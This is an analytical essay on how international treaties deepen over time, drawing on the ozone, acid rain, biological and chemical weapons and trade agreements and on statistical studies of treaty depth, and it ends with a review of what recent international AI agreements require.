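Governments had tried and failed to agree on limits for CFCs before 1985, partly because the evidence was thin. Laboratory work had shown that CFCs could destroy ozone, but nobody had observed damage in the atmosphere. The Vienna Convention therefore contained only what everyone could accept: research, exchanges of information and "appropriate" measures. Governments also passed a resolution asking for a protocol, if possible by 1987. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

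| Adopted | Text | What industrialised countries had to do about CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | Nothing specific |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Freeze at 1986 levels, then cut by 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998 |
| June 1990 | London adjustments | Phase out by 2000 |
| November 1992 | Copenhagen adjustments | Phase out by 1996 |

Governments usually tighten a treaty by amending it, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol has a quicker route for chemicals it already covers. The parties can adjust the limits by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority, and the new limits bind all parties after six months. The original text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), also required the majority to represent at least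 half of the parties' consumption. The parties have always reached consensus, but a reluctant government knew the others could outvote it.

The London adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Adding a new chemical still required an amendment, and states were slower to accept amendments. By September 1999, 170 states had joined the Protocol, but only 136 had accepted the London amendments and 99 the Copenhagen ones, according to DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000).

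The 1987 text also made the 50% cut the default. It would apply unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. A government with second thoughts therefore needed a large coalition to prevent the cut.

The Protocol required governments to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels. By the first review, scientists had found that the damage was worse than they had thought and had identified two more chemicals that destroy ozone. Governments added both to the treaty in London. The panels included people from industry, and some oil and gas companies changed how they fought fires after their employees had served on a panel studying alternatives to halons, another group of ozone-destroying chemicals.

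### Bringing in the outsiders

Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the Montreal Protocol's entry into force. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-members. A country that stayed out to sell CFCs would therefore lose most of its foreign customers. From 1993, any controlled chemicals a member exported to a non-member counted towards the member's own consumption. But the rules exempted non-members that kept to the limits, so they penalised exceeding the limits more than staying out of the treaty.

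Trade limits matter less to a country with a large home market. In 1987 China and India had about two billion people between them but used few CFCs. The Protocol let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. At that rate China and India together could have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world use at the time. Whether the two countries joined on those terms or stayed out, growth in their CFC use could have offset much of the industrialised countries' cuts.

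Governments dealt with this in London with a three-part bargain, according to Dialogue Earth. Industrialised countries would phase out CFCs in the 1990s, developing countries would do so ten years later, and industrialised countries would pay into a Multilateral Fund to help with the cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, conclude that the fund played a key role in persuading China to ratify and comply. They also give weight to China's wish to look like a responsible power and to the ambitions of the agency in charge. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, likewise credits the fund and technology transfer for much of the Protocol's success.

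China and India both ended ordinary CFC production before their 2010 deadline, though as late as 2000 DeSombre thought large developing countries might still refuse to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol. When factories in eastern China secretly used a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the air.

### Whether the treaty or the substitutes came first

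Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, argues that changes in prices and technology move governments more than deliberation does, citing ozone as an example. In his account, the main American producers responded to the growing evidence by quickly developing acceptable substitutes for CFCs, which gave companies such as DuPont a strong reason to lobby for a treaty that would eliminate CFCs. If he is right, the ozone agreements deepened because the substitutes had made it cheap to do so.

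DeSombre gives a different order of events. DuPont stopped looking for new substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and started again only in 1986, after the Vienna Convention and during talks on the Protocol. That year the American industry association concluded that fully satisfactory substitutes would not be available in the foreseeable future. In 1988, the year after the Protocol, DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for use in electronics and food packaging.

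Many other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. DeSombre argues that companies developed them because the Protocol assured them of customers who would have no choice but to buy them. The substitutes became the cheaper option partly because governments raised the price of CFCs through taxes. The United States taxed the standard CFC at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and $5.35 by 1995, and by the middle of the decade many ozone-depleting chemicals cost three times what they would have without the tax. The tax also encouraged smuggling, and in some American ports CFCs were second only to narcotics in smuggled value.

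DeSombre's dates are hard to reconcile with Downs's account, at least for the years before 1987, but they do not prove that the Vienna Convention caused the change. American companies expected stricter rules at home whatever happened abroad, and they wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. The discovery in Antarctica would have alarmed governments even without a convention. Vienna probably gave governments a place to negotiate and industry an early warning, while the binding cuts of 1987 did more to create the market for substitutes.

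### How much Europe would have cut anyway

Parties to the 1979 air pollution convention promised only to "endeavour to limit" pollution and to reduce it "as far as possible". In 1984 they agreed on how to pay for a joint programme that measures air pollution and tracks how it moves between countries. Specific limits followed:

- In 1985 the Helsinki protocol required a 30% cut in sulphur emissions from 1980 levels by 1993.
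- In 1988 the Sofia protocol required a freeze on nitrogen oxides, and also emission standards for major new sources.
- In 1991 the Geneva protocol let each country choose one of three targets for volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog.
- In 1994 the Oslo protocol gave each country its own sulphur target, based on a model of costs and damage to ecosystems. The targets averaged about 51% below 1980 levels.
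- In 1999 the Gothenburg protocol set national caps on four pollutants at once.

Britain stayed out of the uniform 30% cut in 1985 but joined the Oslo protocol, which set different targets for different countries. Those targets brought in an important holdout without weakening the average requirement, which is consistent with Gilligan's argument.

The obligations deepened on paper, but several statistical studies found that the sulphur protocols made no difference. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011), in *Do collective actions clear common air?*, compared countries that ratified the protocols with countries that did not, using data from 30 European countries between 1960 and 2002, and found no significant effect from either the Helsinki or the Oslo protocol. Two earlier studies with smaller samples also found that Helsinki had no effect.

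Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, disputes these results. Aakvik and Tjøtta had allowed each country its own long-run trend, to avoid crediting a treaty with a decline that was already under way. But if a treaty makes emissions fall steadily, their method can count that fall as part of the country's own trend. Isaksen instead compared each country with a weighted mix of non-members whose emissions had followed the same path before the start date.

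| Protocol | Start date in Isaksen's main estimate | Emissions relative to the comparison after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki (sulphur) | 1980 | 23% lower | 22% lower |
| Sofia (nitrogen oxides) | 1987 | 11% lower | 18% lower |
| Geneva (volatile organic compounds) | 1990 | 15% lower | 20% lower |

The sulphur result depends heavily on the start date. The whole gap had opened within five years of 1980, by about the time governments adopted the Helsinki protocol. When Isaksen measures from 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, the effect is small and statistically insignificant. Isaksen attributes the early cuts to the 1979 convention, which had already made sulphur the priority, but also mentions the alternative that countries whose emissions were already falling were more willing to ratify.

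That alternative is hard to dismiss. No government in 1980 could have known that a protocol signed five years later would use that year as its baseline. France was replacing oil- and coal-fired power stations with nuclear ones, mainly for energy security, and a comparison based on emissions before 1980 cannot remove the effect of such a change. So governments would probably have made many of the cuts counted under the Helsinki protocol even without it.

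The evidence for the two later protocols is stronger. Isaksen treats each one as starting only about a year before governments adopted it, and the gap keeps widening afterwards. An earlier study found that nitrogen oxide emissions fell about 2% a year faster in countries that ratified the Sofia protocol.

These estimates leave out Germany because reunification distorted its emissions. Germany's change of position on acid rain is the best example of a weak agreement changing a government's mind, so the convention may have achieved more than Isaksen estimated.

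### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. Britain had proposed a separate convention on them the year before, but the Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. The Soviet Union dropped this condition in 1971, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons.

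The negotiators left out inspections because the Soviet Union refused them and the United States did not insist. Washington had decided biological weapons were of little military use, so it was willing to accept a ban it could not check. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The convention was shallow for the United States because it confirmed a decision already made. It formally required deep changes from the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government ignored it and secretly expanded its programme after signing, partly through institutes disguised as civilian ones. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to breaking the convention only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

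Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to strengthen it. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, though many have often failed to do so. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a binding protocol that would have required governments to declare relevant sites and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat but might expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks needed consensus, so the American refusal ended them.

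The American objection had some merit, because equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons and a laboratory can quickly destroy the evidence. Revill, in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, argues that advances in technology since 2001 may allow kinds of verification that were not feasible then.

The convention now has 189 members but still no independent inspection body (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). In 2022 members set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the opening and worry less about the proposal's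 details. That December Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which then lasted a single day. The American delegation presented its thinking at a lunchtime side event, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*.

By the end of August 2026 the working group had five days of negotiation left. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reported in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that the group had made progress on a body to review new science, but that members were still divided over controls on exports of biological materials and technology. The group's final session opened on 7 December. Members hoped to send recommendations to a review conference in 2027, including a path towards stronger compliance and verification, as Hürriyet Daily News puts it in *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Even if they succeed, they will probably still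 have to negotiate the verification itself.

### A test of starting broad and weak

Some scholars recommend beginning with a weak agreement on purpose. They expect governments to learn from one another inside it and gradually come to want more cooperation. The political scientist George Downs and his co-authors, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom, called this the transformational model and criticised it in a 2000 article, *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design*. The model has four rules:

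- Admit every state, or nearly every state.
- Keep the first obligations soft, with few specific targets or deadlines.
- Require something close to unanimity for decisions.
- Deal with violations by negotiation and avoid penalties.

Downs had published figures from a test of the model in 1998. He and his colleagues started with 50 multilateral environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Fourteen followed all four rules when signed. Another seven had taken what Downs calls a sequential route, in which a smaller group of states accepts stronger enforcement and admits others later.

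The researchers scored each agreement's depth by comparing its members' behaviour at signature with recent published accounts of its impact. The median sequential agreement scored 53% higher than the median transformational one. Nearly a third of the transformational agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The difference in depth remained significant after the researchers allowed for the number of members. The sequential agreements also grew by an average of 308%, a rate that would take a treaty from five founders to about twenty members.

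Downs calls the scale crude, and the comparison has other weaknesses. The baseline is conditions at signature, so the comparison credits a treaty with changes that would have happened without it, and the argument about European sulphur shows how large that error can be. Governments probably choose soft terms for the problems they disagree about most, and progress on those would have been slow under any design. The seven sequential agreements also combined small membership with strong enforcement, so the test cannot separate their effects. Any treaty signed in the early 1990s had only a few years to deepen before the researchers counted.

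The finding that almost a third of the agreements achieved nothing is harder to dismiss, because the baseline tends to overstate what treaties achieve. These agreements could have done some good only if members' behaviour would otherwise have got worse.

Defenders of the gradual route can cite the ozone agreements. DeSombre argues that governments could not have negotiated the later package in 1985, or even in 1987, and that starting with a convention gave them a stronger agreement sooner than waiting would have. This fits the gradual approach that Chayes and Chayes describe.

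But only the Vienna Convention resembles the transformational model. The Montreal Protocol set specific cuts and deadlines, allowed majority decisions and restricted trade with outsiders. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed it on the first day, and the rest of the world joined later. The 1985 sulphur protocol went ahead without Britain and the United States. In both cases, a smaller group built on a weak convention without waiting for everyone else. The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest to following all four rules, and it has deepened least.

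The cases support part of each side's argument. A weak convention can be a useful start, as DeSombre says, provided its more ambitious members can move ahead without the others' consent, which is close to what Downs recommends.

### Why the same method would not work everywhere

A smaller group can do little where the states outside it are the main danger. Downs concedes that his sequential route may accomplish almost nothing in some areas of security and human rights. If Canada and Norway had accepted inspections of their laboratories in 2001, they would have learned nothing about Russian ones. By contrast, each country that cut its use of CFCs reduced the damage to the ozone layer for everyone, and the trade limits gave outsiders a reason to follow.

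It also helped that other countries could measure the result. Governments reported how much of each chemical they produced and traded, and scientists could check the totals against what they measured in the air. A government that suspects a secret weapons laboratory has no comparable measurement. If it cannot tell whether others are keeping their existing promises, it has good reason to refuse deeper ones.

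Cost mattered too. A limited number of companies made CFCs, and some of them could profit from selling the replacements. Regular reviews alone are not enough to deepen an agreement, as the weak pledges under the Paris Agreement show. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs, and a majority of the Paris Agreement's parties cannot impose a deeper cut on a reluctant government.

### When a weak agreement takes a stronger one's place

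A weak agreement can do harm if it removes the pressure for a better one, as may have happened after the 1963 test ban. Governments can say they have dealt with the problem, and a consensus forum can keep control of the subject without making progress on it.

The history of chemical weapons gives some idea of what waiting might have achieved for biological weapons. Governments separated the two subjects in 1971 and kept negotiating over chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which came 21 years after the weak biological weapons treaty, is much stronger. It requires members to declare and destroy their stocks and created an international agency to inspect them.

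Patience explains only part of the difference between the chemical and biological treaties. Chemical arsenals are larger and easier to inspect than biological ones, and the negotiators finished their work after the end of the Cold War. Waiting also gave Iraq time to build up a chemical arsenal in the 1980s and use it on a large scale against Iran. A stronger biological treaty was not possible in 1972 because Moscow would not admit inspectors.

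The convention is more likely to have hindered a stronger agreement after 2001. The American government could reject the protocol and still say that it supported the ban on biological weapons, because the ban already existed. Other members went back to discussing national laws and laboratory safety within the convention. They could have tried to negotiate a verification treaty among themselves, as Canada and its partners had done with landmines, but it would have left out the governments in Washington and Moscow, which had run the largest biological weapons programmes.

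## Are fast agreements shallower when many treaties are compared?

A quick agreement can be weak, like the nuclear ban treaty, or demanding, like the Mine Ban Treaty. To find out which is more common, researchers have to compare many agreements, including slow and forgotten ones.

Most of the large statistical studies test whether deeper agreements have fewer members, or whether agreements change what governments do. They do not test whether agreements arrive fast because they ask for little or leave key states out. A smaller group measures how long negotiations last, mostly for trade agreements. None of them settles whether governments that hurry get a weaker agreement than they would have with more time.

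### Whether demanding treaties attract fewer members

In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006, and the totals ranged from 1 to 180. They also read each text for features such as numerical targets and monitoring, and estimated how each feature changed the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's age and subject.

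| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments do not necessarily have to water down a treaty to attract members. Their results for monitoring and enforcement support this, but numerical targets, the feature in the table closest to depth, are associated with a substantial 30% loss of members. In an earlier draft, they found that targets had a small and statistically insignificant effect, so the result seems to depend on how they set up the analysis.

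The figure for assistance to developing countries corresponds to about seven and a half times as many ratifications, which is too large to attribute to the money alone. Negotiators are most likely to promise such assistance when they want nearly every country to join. Assistance probably does increase ratification, though, since the Multilateral Fund helped bring China into the Montreal Protocol.

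### What a treaty's text can show

Bernauer and colleagues measured depth with yes-or-no questions about the treaty text. They tried finer scales, but too few treaties fell into each category and the scoring became unreliable. With only two values, a 1% reduction target counts the same as a 90% target.

Specific obligations and monitoring can be misleading signs of how much a treaty requires. The whaling convention counts as having both, yet in its early decades its quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch.

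Counting ratifications has a similar weakness. The Kyoto Protocol scores as demanding, with targets, monitoring and enforcement, and it had 109 ratifications in the data. But most of the countries that ratified it were developing countries with no target to meet. The count also gives the absence of the United States no more weight than the absence of a small island.

Bernauer and colleagues accept that many monitoring and enforcement provisions may exist only on paper, giving governments no reason to avoid them. They also accept that negotiators may remove demanding terms before a text is finished, and that the hardest problems may never lead to a treaty at all. Both would make depth seem to deter ratification less than it does. They reply that the number of ratifications would not vary so much if negotiators only wrote texts that suited everyone. That is a fair reply to the extreme version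 of the objection, but negotiators could drop the most demanding provisions and still misjudge what other countries will accept.

Trade agreements have the same problem. *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig) finds that deeper agreements also contain more flexibility, which lets governments partly escape their promises. *Depth and Death* (Besedeš, Moreno-Cruz and Nitsch, 2024) measures how long trade in a given product between two countries lasts. It finds that an agreement makes trade already under way less likely to end, but makes trade that begins afterwards more likely to end. Shallow agreements had larger effects than deep ones.

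So a treaty's text is at best a rough measure of how much the treaty changes conduct. It is more useful for comparing treaties on the same subject, where a 50% cut is clearly more demanding than a 20% cut, than for comparing 211 treaties on subjects as different as oil spills and migratory animals.

### When members have different duties

A division like Kyoto's between industrialised and developing countries may help explain why studies disagree about how depth relates to participation. Farias and Roger (2023), in *Differentiation in Environmental Treaty Making*, identified the environmental agreements that treat developing countries as a separate group. Greater depth goes with higher participation among these agreements, but with lower participation among the rest.

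Gilligan's model would predict this, but only 6% of the agreements differentiate in this way. Those that do also tend to be larger and more recent, so they may have attracted members for other reasons. A treaty can look both deep and popular because a few members have heavy duties while many others have light ones. That may still be a good arrangement if those few members cause most of the problem.

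How governments negotiate also seems to matter. *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* (2021) analyzes 234 trade agreements and finds support for two exceptions to the trade-off between membership and depth. One is a follow-up agreement between several countries that have learned from an earlier pact. The other is a deal between a regional bloc and an outside country, because the bloc's members settle their differences among themselves first, so the talks resemble a two-party negotiation.

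### The GATT and the WTO as they grew

Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, measure depth by estimating how much more two countries trade with each other when both belong to the GATT or the World Trade Organization (WTO), rather than by reading the agreements' text. Their main test covers 1948 to 2012 and has 681,086 observations, each recording one country's imports from another in one year. It controls for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance, and for yearly changes in each country, such as economic growth.

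In 1948, when the GATT had ten full members by one count, membership raised trade by about 20%. The effect faded as more countries joined, and it was no longer statistically significant by about 1964, when there were around 60 members. When the WTO began in 1995 with 98 members, membership raised trade by nearly 50%. That effect was no longer significant by about 2005, when the WTO had 148 members.

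Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making, which gave every new member a veto over new rules. Under the GATT, the losing side in a dispute could also block the ruling. Governments that had promised to lower tariffs could therefore protect their industries in other ways, such as keeping their currencies cheap, and the members could not agree to forbid it.

The estimated effect depends heavily on the method. When Bearce and colleagues include pairs of countries with little or no trade, they find no effect for the GATT at any size, though the WTO's effect still declines. In another dataset, which also counts countries that took part without formally joining, the GATT more than doubled trade at the start, and its effect never disappeared.

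Because membership grew almost every year, the test cannot fully separate the effects of an institution's size from those of its age. The results would look much the same if most of the benefit of joining came in the first few years, or if members gradually lowered their barriers to outsiders too. The evidence is consistent with a trade-off between membership and depth, but doesn't prove that new members caused the decline.

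The WTO's average effect was also twice the GATT's, even though the WTO had more members, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, had 123 participants and took 91 months. Bearce and colleagues credit the United States and the European Community with using their power to force a conclusion, so the large membership slowed deepening but did not prevent it.

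### Enforcement and results

Downs also tried to measure changes in conduct, using the 50 environmental agreements he drew on to test the transformational model. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and five were too vague to classify. Only ten named a penalty or a procedure for imposing one. The correlation between an agreement's depth and the strength of its enforcement was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

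The relationship is strong, but it has more than one explanation. Downs takes it as support for his view that deep cooperation needs penalties. But governments that already intended to change their conduct might accept penalties more readily because they did not expect to face any. The exact figure also deserves little weight because it is based on the same crude scale of depth as his other test.

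Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked as intended, but most of those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian affairs, shipping and security did not, and enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to improve them. An average over so many subjects is a poor guide to any single treaty, but the finding on enforcement matches Downs's.

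If penalties and inspections take a long time to negotiate, quick agreements should achieve less on average, which would support the sceptic. Neither study tests this, because neither compares treaties by how long governments spent negotiating them.

### What studies of negotiation length have found

Trade agreements are the best evidence on speed because there are hundreds of them and they cover similar subjects. India and Sri Lanka signed one after 26 days of talks, while Australia and South Korea took almost 14 years.

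Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, studied 198 trade negotiations since 1990. They compared the provisions of each new agreement with what its members had already accepted in earlier ones, so a promise a country had made before counts as no change. This is closer to the definition of depth than counting provisions, although a country's earlier promises are an imperfect guide to its actual laws.

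Democracies generally finished sooner, perhaps because their leaders wanted a success to show voters before the next election. But they became reluctant when an agreement required them to go further on about 19% or more of their usual provisions. Among democracies, an increase of ten percentage points in this share was associated with about 279 more days of talks. Among less democratic countries, more ambitious agreements did not take significantly longer. Democracies had the most trouble with provisions on services, investment and intellectual property.

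*On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* also found that deeper agreements took longer to negotiate, but it reports some evidence that longer talks lead to faster ratification. Slower ratification in parliament may therefore offset some of the time governments save by rushing negotiations.

Other results fit the sceptical reading less well. Moser and Rose found that agreements covering both goods and services took no longer than those covering only goods. The number of countries negotiating mattered more, and so did whether they came from different regions. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was among the most ambitious agreements of the period, judged by what its members had accepted before. Yet the United States, Canada and Mexico signed it about 18 months after talks began, compared with a median of about 21 months for the 198 negotiations.

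Some delays have nothing to do with an agreement's terms. China postponed trade talks with Norway in 2010 after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. Comparisons of treaties will give the wrong answer if they count such delays as time spent negotiating deeper agreements.

On balance, ambitious trade agreements seem to take longer to negotiate, at least among democracies. This does not show that haste makes agreements less ambitious, because governments that want only lower tariffs would not add investment rules if they negotiated for another year. To separate the effect of haste from that of modest aims, a researcher would need cases where something unrelated to the governments' aims shortened the negotiations, such as a deadline set by an outside event.

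Tarlea's *The Suspense of Trade Agreements* tests how the length of negotiations affects later growth in trade. No result from that comparison could settle whether fast agreements are shallower, because governments may spend longer on agreements with the partners that matter most to them, and trade with those partners might have grown anyway.

It is also uncertain how far the trade results apply elsewhere. Trade negotiators have made many similar deals and can often start from an old text, while governments negotiating about a new weapon or technology have no such text. The study of expiry dates by Bearce and colleagues went beyond trade, but it tested how long agreements were meant to last, not how much they required.

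Time to entry into force is an even poorer substitute, because it depends largely on the threshold that negotiators write into the final clauses. That threshold was far lower for the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents than for Kyoto.

### The trouble with a list of surprisingly fast treaties

A list of treaties reached sooner than expected can show that quick agreement is possible, but it can't show whether speed makes agreements weak.

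Testing whether haste makes treaties shallow requires comparing quick treaties with slow ones. Suppose governments conclude 100 treaties, 20 of them quickly, and 16 of the quick ones are shallow. If 64 of the 80 slow treaties are shallow too, the share is 80% in both groups and haste has made no difference. Someone who reads only about the quick treaties would miss this and might blame haste.

Choosing treaties because they were surprisingly fast adds a bias in the other direction. Observers expect long delays mainly when a treaty requires a lot from its parties or when the parties distrust each other. A quick deal on a minor matter surprises nobody, so it never gets onto the list. The list will then contain too many demanding treaties, which makes speed and depth look easier to combine than they are.

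Lists of agreements also omit failed attempts, such as the Doha Round and the verification protocol for biological weapons that the United States rejected in 2001. If ten groups of governments each try to conclude a demanding treaty within a year and only one succeeds, the list will include only that success. Anyone using it to estimate the chances of an eleventh attempt will be far too optimistic.

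Lechner and Wüthrich partly deal with this by also estimating which countries open trade talks. They find that countries are more likely to start negotiating if their earlier agreements contain similar provisions. So even a complete record of negotiations leaves out many of the hardest cases, because those governments never began talks.

A better test would cover every negotiation that governments opened on a subject over several decades, including those that collapsed. Researchers would record what each government wanted at the start and follow the talks to the end. Outside trade, governments often keep their opening positions secret, which would make this hard, but even 50 such histories would be more informative than a longer list of successful negotiations.

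### Fast or slow, shallow or deep

The table below sorts some well-known agreements by speed and depth. Speed is the time from the start of formal talks, or from the formal decision to hold them, to the adoption or signing of the text. Anything under three years counts as fast. Depth is how much the agreement required of its members, regardless of which states stayed out.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
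| **Fast** | GATT's second tariff round, 1949 (4 months) | GATT's first tariff round, 1947 (6 months) |
| | Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 (4 months) | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 (11 months) |
| | Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 (7 months) | NAFTA, 1992 (18 months) |
| **Slow** | Paris Agreement, 2015 (4 years) | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 (nearly 5 years) |
| | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 (over 3 years) | INF Treaty, 1987 (6 years) |
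| | | Uruguay Round, 1994 (over 7 years) |
| | | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 (12 years) |

All four combinations exist, but the number of agreements in each box doesn't show how common that combination is, because the examples were hand-picked. Some placements are debatable, since the accident conventions created a new duty to warn other countries and the test ban was deep only for tests above ground. The INF Treaty and the test ban count as slow here, although people remember them for their quick final stages.

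The two early tariff rounds are useful to compare because the same institution held them only two years apart. Both were quick, but the cuts in 1949 were far more modest, so the length of the talks had little to do with the difference in depth. Bearce and colleagues point out that tariffs were very high after the war, so governments in 1947 could start with easy cuts that still made a large difference. By 1949 they had already made many of those cuts, and the new round had fewer participants, 13 compared with 23.

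The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest example of a slow agreement that was worth the wait. Governments in Geneva set up a working group on it in 1980 and finished the text in 1992. Members have since destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under international inspection. The United States finished last, in July 2023.

Negotiators spent some of those 12 years working out how inspectors could check chemical plants without learning trade secrets, and several governments held trial inspections at home. But much of the delay was political. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory short-notice inspections only in 1987, and the United States insisted until 1991 on keeping a small stock of chemical weapons until every country able to make them had joined. If both had changed their positions five years earlier, the convention might have been finished much sooner and been just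 as strong.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is also less deep than the tonnage of destroyed weapons suggests. In 1985 the US Congress had already ordered the army to destroy its older chemical weapons, so a large part of the American stock would have been destroyed anyway. Even so, the convention was the first worldwide treaty to ban a whole class of weapons and send inspectors to verify the ban, and its members include the United States, Russia, China and India.

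The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement took more than three years to negotiate but requires little of its members. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate it, missed their deadline of May 2024, and adopted it in May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. It calls on members to improve disease monitoring and health systems but leaves them wide discretion over how. It promotes the transfer of vaccine technology on mutually agreed terms, so companies and governments can refuse to share it. It also states that the organisation gains no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

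Governments put off the hardest part of the negotiation. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines and medicines in return for sharing samples of dangerous viruses, while richer countries wanted to protect the manufacturers. The agreement left the detailed rules for this exchange to an annex, which governments had to adopt before anyone could sign the main text. After three years of talks, they had agreed to weak duties and still had to negotiate the exchange that would give the agreement most of its practical value.

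## What have the quick international AI agreements required so far?

In June 2023 the British government announced a summit on AI safety. Less than five months later, on 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. Governments have since concluded a treaty on AI, several more declarations and three understandings between the United States and China. None of these agreements directly obliges a frontier developer to do anything. The treaty could lead to new duties through national law, but it lets each government decide how much to ask of private companies.

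### The Bletchley Declaration

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that the companies building them have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They encouraged those companies to be open about how they measure and reduce risks. The governments themselves promised to cooperate on research, develop their own policies and meet again.

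The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, and companies could still release their next models as planned. Britain probably got both the United States and China to sign it within five months because it required so little.

Defenders of weak first steps can point to the international panel that Britain later commissioned to review the evidence on AI risks. The panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published its first full report in January 2025. The scientific programme of Europe's 1979 air pollution convention led Germany to change its position on acid rain, but it is harder to name a government that has changed its position because of the AI report.

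The next agreement was more specific, but work on it soon stalled. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

### The Council of Europe convention

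The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In April 2022 one of its committees began negotiating a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, building on preparatory work that started in 2019. The organisation adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, but China took no part.

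The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only one of the quick agreements that will bind its members in international law. Members must assess the risks of AI, ensure that its use respects human rights, and give people a way to complain. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf.

The rules for other companies are looser. A government must "address" the risks these companies create, but it can either apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". This choice was a compromise with the United States, which had pressed for a treaty that left private companies out. A government could meet the requirement largely by pointing to laws it already has.

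Three exemptions further reduce the convention's effect on frontier developers. Members don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside it altogether. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. So a company that trains a very capable model and keeps it in-house would mostly fall outside the convention, even though some of the most serious risks might arise at that stage.

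The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It still did not have them more than a year after it opened for signature. President Biden's administration signed for the United States, but ratification is unlikely because President Trump opposes international AI rules. If the United States never ratifies, the other governments will have weakened the text for a country that did not join. They weakened it to keep the United States in rather than to finish early, since two years is not especially fast.

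### Human control over nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials held one formal round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States had to change nothing to agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, because it had already promised this publicly in 2022, as had Britain and France. China had not made this promise before, but there is no public sign that its military had planned to hand the decision to a machine. The statement therefore required little of either country when it was made. It could require more in the 2030s if faster missiles or better software tempt either side to automate, but neither could check whether the other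 had complied, because an outsider cannot see how much a president's decision rests on a computer's recommendation.

A frontier developer had no new duties under it. The statement concerned what armed forces do with software, and only for one decision.

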